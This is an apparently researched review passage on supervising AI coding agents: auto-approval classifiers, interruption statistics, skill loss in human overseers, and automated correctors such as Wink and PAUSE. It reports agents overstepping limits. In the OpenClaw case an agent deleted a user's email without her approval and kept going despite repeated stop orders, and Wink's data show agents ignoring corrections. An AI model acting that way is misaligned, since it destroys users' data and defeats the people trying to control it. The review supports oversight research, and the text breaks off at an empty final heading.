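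Among Team and Enterprise customers, developers who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for merging into a shared program. Here too, some of the difference may have existed before they switched, because developers who adopt a new mode early are probably those who already delegate the most. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their value.

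Someone also has to review the extra code. At Nuro, a self-driving company, agents in auto mode work overnight and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. One review at the end replaces hundreds of approvals along the way, but a mistake can go uncorrected for up to a night. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents write, and 55 percent found it difficult to review changes that were large or spread over many files. Developers may spend part of the time they save on prompts reviewing this code.

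### Why plans get more scrutiny

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, but only 3 percent of its requests for permission. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans, which is probably right. But the two rates would differ even if people looked equally hard at both, because a plan contains many decisions and one bad decision is enough to reject it. If a plan has 16 independent decisions and users object to each 3 percent of the time, they will reject about 39 percent of plans.

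Rejecting a plan also takes little effort. In Claude Code, the user selects "No, keep planning" and can type what the agent should change. The agent hasn't made any edits yet, so the user loses only a little time. Users therefore often reject a plan in order to correct it, whereas refusing a command is closer to just blocking an action.

There is still reason to think that users give each decision in a plan more attention than they give a prompt for a single command, which usually tells them less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and displays of changed lines give users the most information, while the typical prompt in commercial agents is a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but the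 script can contain anything, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully can't tell what it will do to their files.

Users can also judge a plan better than a single command. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent named a risky command. A plan shows most of these problems early, and only the user knows what the task was meant to be. A model can often judge as well as the user whether a command will damage a server.

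In Claude Code's current design, the first option for approving a plan also starts auto mode, so the user judges the plan's direction and a classifier checks the individual commands.

### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor, a rival coding tool, has made a similar change. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a checker that is now the default for new users. They argue that asking for permission too often is itself a safety problem, because people stop reading the requests.

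Lists of approved commands and a sandbox (a closed-off area in which the agent can do little damage) handle most actions, so Auto-review judges only a small share. It is stricter when more is at stake. As in Claude Code, when the checker blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation and can often find a safer way to do the job. But Cursor's checker can open files before it decides, so it can read a script the agent wants to run, which the user with the one-line prompt could not easily do.

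Auto-review blocks about 4 percent of the actions it judges, and about 7 percent of conversations contain at least one interruption for the user. Previously, some business customers had seen roughly 40 percent of actions blocked. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10 percent of Claude Code sessions in auto mode include at least one block. These figures don't show which tool disturbs people more, because after a block in either tool, the agent often takes another route without involving the user.

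These rates all measure convenience and don't show whether the checker is safe, since one that approved every action would never interrupt anyone. Gomes and McPeak tested theirs on 6,122 labeled actions from Cursor's own developers and on invented dangerous cases, but they don't report how many dangerous actions it misses. They also looked for commands that the checker allowed on some runs and blocked on others, and treated them as a sign that its instructions were unclear.

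### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Removing permission prompts that nobody reads may reduce the demands on people's attention but also weaken their ability to supervise agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agent design wears down the skills supervision needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can review them, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is right if it passes its tests. As people do less of the work themselves, they get worse at recognizing when it has gone wrong.

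The argument goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed chemical plants and flight decks. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over in an emergency. Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose the skill to take over if they don't use it. A skilled operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and then has to correct the overshoot. Operators also need more skill than usual in an emergency.

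Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, checking those decisions one by one is, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task" for the operator.

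This supports auto mode in one respect, because Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm must watch for rare faults. She then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. In Claude Code, a user who hasn't followed the session must suddenly make decisions after the third block in a row, when something unusual is probably happening. Manual operators in the plants she described came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Unlike the pilot of an aircraft in trouble, a Claude Code user can at least take that long, because the agent waits for an answer.

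Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop that the 1983 article didn't have to consider. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that write more that way, which would lead users to check even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure this effect.

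Their evidence for lost skill is also mostly indirect. It includes studies of essay writing with chatbots and of people who rely too much on AI answers, but no long-term comparison of developers who supervise agents with developers who don't. The decline in Anthropic's tester study happened within single sessions, so it reflects lost attention, which a break might restore. Skill fades over months, and an engineer who writes little code may lose it without noticing.

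### Remedies, and the case for intervening instead

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for the companies that build agents and those that use them. Several would make approval rarer but more deliberate:

- Before seeing the agent's recommendation, the person writes down their own view.
- At important moments, the software asks what assumption an approval rests on.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.
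- Automated checks handle whatever doesn't require human judgment.

Other measures protect the person over a longer period. Companies can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for sheer output. They can also make sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving. Bainbridge similarly recommended manual practice, suggesting that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

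Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors, like the seeded checks in Weber and Taneja's scheme. Bainbridge warned against a similar practice, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators will stop trusting it. Planted errors are probably safe if reviewers know the company uses them and the errors never take effect. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording how people review amounts to workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against the reviewers.

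Auto mode fits part of this program because it is an automated check that saves human attention for other decisions. It doesn't address the other parts, such as practice, breaks and incentives. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools alone can't provide those because users' employers have to organize them.

The developers reply that people stay in control by being able to intervene when it matters, and that approving every step adds little to that control. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users both approve more automatically and interrupt more often. But a pause button works only if users recognize a mistake before its consequences spread, as the Internet Society notes in its announcement of a discussion with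 Mitchell and Passi.

Whether interrupting an agent is enough depends on the mistake. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong module can stop it after ten minutes and lose only that work. But an agent can delete a database in a second, too fast for anyone to interrupt, so something has to check that action beforehand. The evidence favors giving most of this checking to software, but auto mode still missed 11 percent of the planted commands and 17 percent of the real cases. Anthropic therefore recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They will do this better if they still make some of those changes by hand.

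## Interrupting a coding agent while it works

A developer who no longer approves each command can still correct a coding agent by typing a message while it works. Depending on the key they press, the message stops the agent, reaches it between two tool calls or waits for the end of the turn. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file. A turn is the agent's work between two human messages, but Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex count a message that the agent picks up while working as part of the same turn.

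### Where the message goes

In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for instructions. Pressing Enter sends a message without stopping the agent. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent reads the message as soon as the current tool calls finish and adjusts before its next step. Ctrl+Enter delivers the message at once, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. A running shell command moves to the background and keeps going, but if the agent is only writing a response, Ctrl+Enter interrupts the turn.

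In Codex, Enter also adds the message to the current turn, while Tab saves it for the next one, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. For developers who build Codex into their own software, OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists a command that adds a message to the turn in progress. OpenAI also provides them with a command that cancels the turn.

Suppose the agent edits the wrong module at noon and starts a six-minute test run at 12:02. The developer notices the mistake and has a correction ready at 12:04. Without the correction, the agent's turn would last until 12:30.

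| What the developer does | Agent reads the correction | Correction delay | Test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent, then sends the message (Esc) | 12:04 | 4 minutes | Lost |
| Sends the message at once (Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code) | 12:04 | 4 minutes | Continues in the background |
| Sends it between tool calls (Enter) | 12:08 | 8 minutes | Finished |
| Saves it for the next turn (Tab in Codex) | 12:30 | 30 minutes | Finished |

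Here the developer should probably stop the agent, because the tests are checking an edit that nobody wants. If the correction were only about a function's name, letting the tests finish would be worth the extra four minutes. Pressing Esc also lets the developer halt the agent as soon as something looks wrong and work out how to word the correction while it is stopped. But interrupting a command partway can leave its work half done, for example with only some files moved.

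Saving a message for the next turn suits a follow-up task better than a correction. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that the app's "Steer" feature applied a message only after the current turn had finished. The user liked this because it let them line up several tasks in advance, but a correction sent this way would arrive too late to stop a mistake during the current turn.

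A message can also arrive without taking effect right away. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, a guide for developers who build on the GPT-6 models, explains that "accepted" means only that the message is in the queue. The server first finishes the current piece of output and any of OpenAI's own tools that are already running. If the agent is waiting for an approval, a user who types an objection instead must still answer the approval request before the model reads the objection. Claude Code shows queued messages in gray until the agent starts responding to them, and users can take one back by pressing the up arrow, which is useful if the agent has meanwhile fixed the problem itself.

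None of these options undoes what the agent has already done. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can return to an earlier state by pressing Esc twice, but this doesn't cover changes to a database or a live website. In Codex, pressing Esc twice lets the user edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch of the conversation. OpenAI refers users to git, the standard version-control tool, to roll back file changes.

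### How often people step in

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on its models. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the conversations, so Claude classified them. For Claude Code, they could also time each turn, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

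The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months, but the longest turns had grown. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the reason. Users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious tasks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, when many new users were joining.

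Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 percent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced ones. Anthropic also categorized the reasons for stopping in 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

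| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
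| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

So people often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. If these shares also hold for experienced users, who interrupt 9 percent of turns, they stop the agent to add context or correct it in only about 3 percent of turns.

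The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. This suggests the agent can sometimes recognize when it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right moments.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged how difficult each task was and whether it succeeded. The two figures are also not fully comparable, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, whereas the intervention average appears to cover all sessions.

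*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check based on public data. The researchers released their collection of coding sessions in April 2026 and have kept adding to it. By September it held almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records their sessions and tracks which lines of code the agent wrote. About 69 percent of the data comes from Claude Code, and the researchers used only that part to study interruptions.

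| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Data from | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Up to September 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns interrupted by the user | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 4.5% |
| Prompts that push back on the previous turn | Not reported | About 46% |

Pushback here means that the user's next message corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something failed. A language model labeled the messages, after the researchers compared several models with human experts.

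The two sources disagree about how often the agent asks questions. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call this surprising and don't establish why it happens. The two teams may have defined a question differently. Auto mode, which spread during 2026, also discourages clarifying questions.

The table also doesn't clearly show whether turns are still getting longer. The longest turns are longer in SWE-chat, but the typical turn is shorter, and the users are a different group, early adopters who work in public and volunteered their logs. Within SWE-chat, the interruption rate stayed about the same over time, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20 percent in February to over 50 percent in recent months.

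### Why most corrections come after the turn

In SWE-chat, pushback after a turn is about ten times as common as an interruption during one. Much of the difference is due to how short turns are. Half are over in about 20 seconds and nine in ten within a minute and a half. A developer who needs 30 seconds to understand what the agent is doing and type an objection can't interrupt most turns, even if they watch every one.

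Many developers don't watch a coding agent while it works. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, most of whom looked at the agent's work only once it had finished. The others followed the intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. Waiting until the end is a reasonable way to save attention, since some mistakes show up only in the finished product. For example, while the agent is still writing the code, a developer could hardly know that a new button will do nothing when clicked.

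Correcting the agent at the end also takes less effort, since the user has to write the next message anyway and has no running work to disrupt. The counts somewhat overstate the difference between pushback and interruptions, because pushback includes complaints about failures as well as corrections, and a message that reaches the agent between tool calls without stopping it may not count as an interruption.

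The ten-to-one ratio also counts a 20-second turn the same as a 55-minute one, although a correction made after the turn ends means redoing at most 20 seconds of work in the first case and can mean redoing most of an hour in the second. Interrupting is therefore most useful in the small share of turns that run for many minutes, and those turns barely affect the overall rate.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

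Anthropic suggests that auto-approval and interruptions rise together because experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and they may have a better instinct for when to do so.

This is plausible, but the interruption rate could have risen without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose all users interrupt at the same rate per minute. If a user interrupts 5 percent of turns, and the turns then become 1.8 times as long, the share of interrupted turns rises to

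1 − 0.95^1.8 ≈ 9 percent

which is the whole of the increase that Anthropic found.

Some evidence suggests that people who know more give the agent longer stretches of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the agent took about five actions per prompt with a novice and about twelve with an expert. If the chance of an interruption depends only on the number of actions, that difference would raise a 5 percent interruption rate to nearly 12 percent. But much of the difference reflects the kinds of tasks experts choose. After adjusting for this and other factors, Anthropic found 9 percent more actions for each step up its five-point scale of expertise, or about 41 percent more from bottom to top. That would raise the interruption rate from 5 to about 7 percent.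 Longer turns might therefore explain between half and all of the increase in interruptions. This estimate is rough because expertise in a subject is different from experience with Claude Code.

Experienced and new users also differ in other ways. The auto-approval figures come from people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Many of the newcomers in the comparison will never use the tool that heavily. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. And by default, the tool at the time asked users to approve every action. This pushed new users toward refusing a command at the prompt, while experienced users with auto-approval would have had to interrupt it.

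An interruption can mean that the user is alert or that the agent is doing badly. Anthropic treats more interruptions by experienced users as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer interventions by its own staff as a sign that the agent has improved. Both interpretations may be right, so the number of interruptions alone isn't enough to judge whether supervision is good. It also leaves out every mistake the user failed to notice.

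Outcomes are better evidence. In the later Anthropic study, sessions with users rated as novices achieved "verified success" 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and that there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Sessions that ran into trouble showed a similar pattern:

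| Sessions that hit trouble | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These comparisons adjust for the type and value of the task, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. They suggest that people who understand the problem are better at getting an agent back on track. But Claude rated the user's expertise from the same transcript as the outcome, partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way round, so a user who steered well was more likely to be rated an expert. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of practice with the tool, because a developer with a thousand sessions can still be a novice in a new programming language.

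SWE-chat suggests that users who object to nearly half of what an agent does can still miss problems that don't show when they try out the program. Users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote all of the committed code or only part of it. Yet commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when a person and the agent shared the work and 0.12 when people wrote all the code. A scanning program counted the flaws, and the projects may have differed in other ways.

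To find out whether people get better at supervising agents, researchers would have to follow the same users over time on comparable tasks and count the mistakes they miss as well as the ones they catch. Neither of the newer data sets has this information. So far, the evidence that knowledge of the subject helps is fairly good, and much stronger than the evidence that experience with the tool does.

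### Correcting one step and keeping the rest

Even an alert user may not know which step to correct. Yan and colleagues' interviewees complained that agents' summaries described work without showing that it had been done, and that agents reported errors without explaining their causes. Once something had gone wrong, the users felt they had to either let the agent continue and risk spreading the mistake or start over and lose the steps that had gone well.

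The researchers built VibeTrace, an add-on to the coding agent OpenCode, to give users a third choice. It draws the execution trace, the record of everything the agent did, as a diagram that grows while the agent works. Each action is a point, arrows show which actions led to which, and failed actions are red. Clicking a point brings up the matching part of the conversation, and hovering over it shows the action's details and output.

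One participant in a later test asked the agent to compare two designs for a chat program and present the results as a web page. The page never appeared, and the diagram showed three errors as red points. The first was harmless, because a search service had refused one request but answered the next ones. The other two occurred because the agent had no access to the tool for writing files. It first tried to put its notes into a single command, which was too long, and then called the missing tool anyway. The user could fix both errors by granting write access. A plain list of the three errors would have made it harder to see that one didn't matter and that the other two needed the same fix.

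To correct a step, the user picks a point in the diagram and "forks" the run there. The agent keeps everything up to that point, receives the user's feedback and continues on a new branch, while the old branch stays visible for comparison. Another participant had the agent build a web app that suggests meals, but disliked the colors and style it chose. They forked the run just before the agent began to build, keeping the earlier discussion about features, and told the agent to settle the design first. It then asked several questions about style and produced a version the participant preferred. As with Claude Code's checkpoints, forking can't recall an email or reverse a change to somebody else's server.

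Yan and colleagues tested VibeTrace's diagram with 20 people who had used coding agents. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. They saw the diagram for five of the runs and OpenCode's usual text log for the other five.

| | Text log | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 s | 44.0 s |

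Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and chose short excerpts with a clear answer, so the advantage may be smaller in a developer's own work, where nobody points out that there is an error to find. Still, someone who understands a problem in 44 seconds rather than 100 has a better chance of interrupting the agent in time.

Eight expert users then tried the whole system on two programming tasks. Six spent most of their time in the diagram, while the other two mainly used the ordinary conversation. The eight users gave the system an average usability score of 85.9 out of 100. They typically started with a question about one part of the run and used the diagram to find the relevant step, rather than following everything the agent did. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the diagram helped them finish sooner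 or get better results.

VibeTrace also turns successful corrections into "skills", written instructions that the agent can look up in later tasks. After the participant with the meal application accepted the new version, the system wrote a skill instructing the agent to agree on the visual design before building a web page. The agent followed it in that person's next similar project.

To test these skills, Yan and colleagues let the agent learn from 30 programming problems, then ran it five times on each of 20 others. It solved 68 percent of them, compared with 65 percent for an agent without skills, a difference of three runs in a hundred that could easily be chance. The average run took 14.5 percent less time, which is a clearer improvement. No people took part. When a run failed, software forked it and added the same hint each time, telling the agent to look harder for the root cause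 and make a small fix. A person who chose the right step and explained what was wrong with it might help more, but Yan and colleagues did not measure how much work that saves over sending an ordinary correction at the end of the turn.

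## Corrections that do not take hold

In February 2026, an AI agent kept deleting Summer Yue's email after she told it to stop. Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct by chat message. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), she had tried it on a test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one.

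Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting without asking. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. The agent stopped only when she killed all the processes there, according to one of her messages in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

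Reports differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue blamed compaction, a step in which the agent's software summarizes earlier messages to save space. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this step, and the summary lost her instruction. This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis, and two details complicate it. In a reply that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Gizmodo also reports that the agent later said it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence against Yue's explanation, because she had just reminded the agent that it lacked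 her approval, and language models often describe their own earlier behavior unreliably.

A lost instruction can explain why the agent started deleting, but not why three orders to stop had no effect. The model may not have seen them in time. An early copy of OpenClaw's documentation, in the files of openskynet, lists "collect" as the default setting. Under this setting, the software holds new messages until the current run ends and then delivers them together. One of the agent's commands carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", so the run might have ended only when there was nothing left to delete. If Yue had chosen a different setting, the model may have read her orders and disregarded them. The published accounts don't show which happened.

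OpenClaw also had a stop command that didn't depend on the model. Readers told Yue that the software reacts to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She had used other words. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, add "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the phrases that stop the agent. The phrase must be the whole message, so "do not do that before Friday" wouldn't halt the agent. The developers have also since changed how the software handles new messages by default. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, it now tries to pass them into the current run.

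### How a summary drops a rule

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window holds the conversation and everything the agent reads, so a large inbox can fill it. When a session nears the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary, a process called compaction, and keeps the recent ones as they are, according to a copy of its documentation from OpenClawBot. If the summary mentions the task but not the words "don't action until I tell you to", the restriction is missing from the model's context unless the model looks up the old messages. Weeks of testing on a small inbox could hardly have revealed this problem, because a small inbox may never trigger compaction.

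*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a very similar case. A user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and tells it not to act yet, and at first the agent complies. The compaction summary then leaves out the restriction and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. The instruction to continue did damage only because the user assumed the restriction still applied and the agent no longer had it.

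*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. This is probably because the agent can recover a feature request from the files it has already written, whereas obeying "don't touch the payment module" leaves no trace in the code. A user who sees the agent still building the right program may therefore wrongly assume that it still has the restrictions.

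Standard tests mostly miss this loss of instructions. For models with context windows of a million tokens (word fragments), forcing compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens barely changed task scores. Most of what the agent needs in those tests is in files it can read again, while many instructions in a real session exist only in the conversation. Losses also accumulate over a long run. If each compaction had a 5 percent chance of dropping a particular rule, the rule would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten compactions.

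### Wink: corrections from an automated observer

A correction can also fail while it is still in the context window. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that watches Meta's coding agents and corrects them automatically.

At fixed intervals, a second language model checks the record of the agent's work for known kinds of misbehavior while the agent keeps working. If it finds a problem, the software adds a short list of dos and don'ts to the agent's context after the agent's next action. The developer doesn't see this list. Because the agent doesn't wait, the correction can arrive late, and sometimes the agent has already recovered by itself.

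The categories come from hundreds of runs that developers had marked with "Dislike". Specification drift means the agent ignores instructions or makes changes nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mainly infinite loops, such as repeatedly rereading an unchanged file. Tool call failures are repeated errors in tool use, such as passing invalid arguments. A classifier then checked 42,920 runs from five weeks of ordinary use for these problems. The recovery rates in the table come from a separate set of 10,554 runs in which Wink stepped in.

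| Misbehavior | Share of ordinary runs | Recovery after one correction | Recovery in runs with several corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | 16.0% ignored instructions; 6.6% made unrequested changes | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning problems | 5.2% | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Tool call failures | 14.0% | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| All | 29.2% | 90.9% | 79.1% |

The 90.9 percent figure overstates recovery, because an agent that doesn't recover after one correction will often get another, which moves its run into the last column. The rate for both groups together is 84.9 percent. A language model judged recovery from the 15 steps after each correction. When the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand, about one in seven of the recoveries it had reported was wrong. The model also counted unclear cases as failures, which partly offsets this error.

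These rates don't show how many agents would have recovered without help. To find out, Nanda and colleagues ran the observer every five steps on two groups of runs and delivered its corrections to only one group. The observer found misbehavior in 18.6 percent of its checks without corrections and 15.1 percent with them, so the corrections reduced misbehavior by about a fifth.

In a live test, Wink was switched on for half of the traffic for 15 days. Developers in that half stepped in 4.2 percent less often per session, their agents used 5.3 percent fewer tokens, and the share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29 to 5.07 percent. All three differences are statistically significant but small, partly because about 70 percent of runs had none of these problems. Developers also interrupt agents for reasons no observer can detect, such as to supply a fact only they know.

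### Which corrections agents follow

Four members of the team also read a random sample of runs to see why agents had recovered or failed to.

| Recovered | Share | Not recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got out of an infinite loop | 39% | The agent ignored the correction | 37% |
| The correction restated the task with an updated plan | 26% | The agent ended the task too early | 22% |
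| The correction told the agent not to overdo it | 17% | Tools or the code editor broke down | 19% |
| The correction supplied the right tool arguments | 17% | Conflicting code changes were hard to merge | 11% |
| | | The agent misjudged its own state | 11% |

The 39 percent is a share of all recoveries, not of all loops. Loops were probably the easiest to correct because the instruction can be very specific, such as telling the agent that it already has a file's contents and should stop reading it. It is also easy to see whether the agent has complied. But in runs with several corrections, reasoning problems had the lowest recovery rate, so an agent that returns to a loop may have a more serious problem than one that has used a tool incorrectly.

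If the sample is representative, agents ignored the correction in roughly 6 percent of the runs in which Wink intervened. Nanda and colleagues don't explain why. An agent might give more weight to a message from its user than to an automatic reminder, so the figure doesn't apply directly to human corrections. In the researchers' comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2 against 18.7 percent of runs) but got into loops more often (3.6 against 2.2 percent). Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

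### PAUSE: one plan before the first edit

Wink checks at fixed intervals, which may not be when advice is most useful. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests a single intervention, made when a coding agent first asks to edit one of the program's source files. Software can recognize this point without a model. PAUSE blocks the edit, and a separate planning model reads the task and everything the agent has done so far, then writes one plan that names the likely cause of the bug, the code to change and the intended repair. The agent receives the plan and continues with its context and files intact. It can propose the same edit again but doesn't have to.

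By this point the agent has usually finished most of its research. Of 500 recorded runs, 476 included a source-code edit, and the median first edit came 60 percent of the way through the agent's actions. Unlike Wink, PAUSE doesn't need to detect a problem, which matters because an agent can work methodically toward the wrong repair.

The researchers tested PAUSE on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The coding agent ran on Qwen3-Coder, a small open-weight model, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the plans. They compared PAUSE with LivePlan, which asks for advice when fixed rules detect trouble such as repetition, and with SICA, in which a model reviews the run repeatedly.

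| Guidance | Solved, Verified | Solved, Multilingual | Cost of the advising model, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 28.3% | $0 |
| When rules detect trouble (LivePlan) | 61.8% | 39.3% | $26 |
| Once, before the first edit (PAUSE) | 65.0% | 43.0% | $26 |
| Periodic review (SICA) | 67.6% | 44.3% | $232 |

A single plan produced 85 percent of the gain from periodic review on one benchmark and 92 percent on the other. The results suggest that on these tasks frequent reviews added little to what a single plan achieved. Periodic review also nearly doubled the amount of text that the coding agent itself processed. PAUSE's lead over LivePlan and its shortfall against SICA are both small enough to be due to chance, so the results don't establish that PAUSE is better than LivePlan or equal to SICA.

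### Timing, frequency and the quality of the advice

There is only weak evidence that PAUSE works because it intervenes at the right moment. Patel and colleagues restored each of 161 failed runs at four different points, each time giving the agent a new plan and the same number of further steps.

| Where the agent resumed | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|
| After 20% of its actions | 26.7% |
| After its last recorded reasoning before the first edit | 34.8% |
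| Immediately before the first edit | 31.1% |
| After 90% of its actions | 31.1% |

None of the alternatives differs significantly from the second row, the position the researchers use for repairing recorded failures. In live runs, PAUSE intervenes immediately before the edit, but in this test that position did no better than waiting until the run was nearly over. The results weakly suggest that a plan can come too early, before the agent has learned enough about the bug. There is little evidence that a late plan is less effective, though it does waste more work, which this test doesn't count.

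The quality of the advice mattered far more. In a slightly larger set of 223 failed runs, the agent repaired 4.0 percent when it resumed without advice and 5.8 percent when a message asked it to reconsider its reasoning. It repaired 5.4 percent with a plan from its own model and 35.4 percent with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the benefit of PAUSE therefore comes from a stronger model planning for a weaker one, so a developer whose agent already runs on the strongest model may gain much less. Poor advice can also do harm. Of 178 resumed runs that had originally succeeded, 26 failed with plans from a weaker model, compared with 10 without any plan.

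So for bug repairs of this length, one well-informed correction achieves most of what constant checking does. This probably doesn't extend to work that lasts for hours. PAUSE never updates its plan, so it can't respond to later mistakes by the agent or to test results that show the plan is wrong. It also depends on detecting the first edit. With a third agent program, Pi, it raised the share of solved tasks by only 6 percentage points, probably in part because the agent sometimes changed the code through shell commands, which PAUSE doesn't intercept.

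The trigger itself could be useful elsewhere. If software had paused Yue's agent when it first tried to delete an email, that single check would have prevented the damage, whatever the summary had left out.

### Steerability

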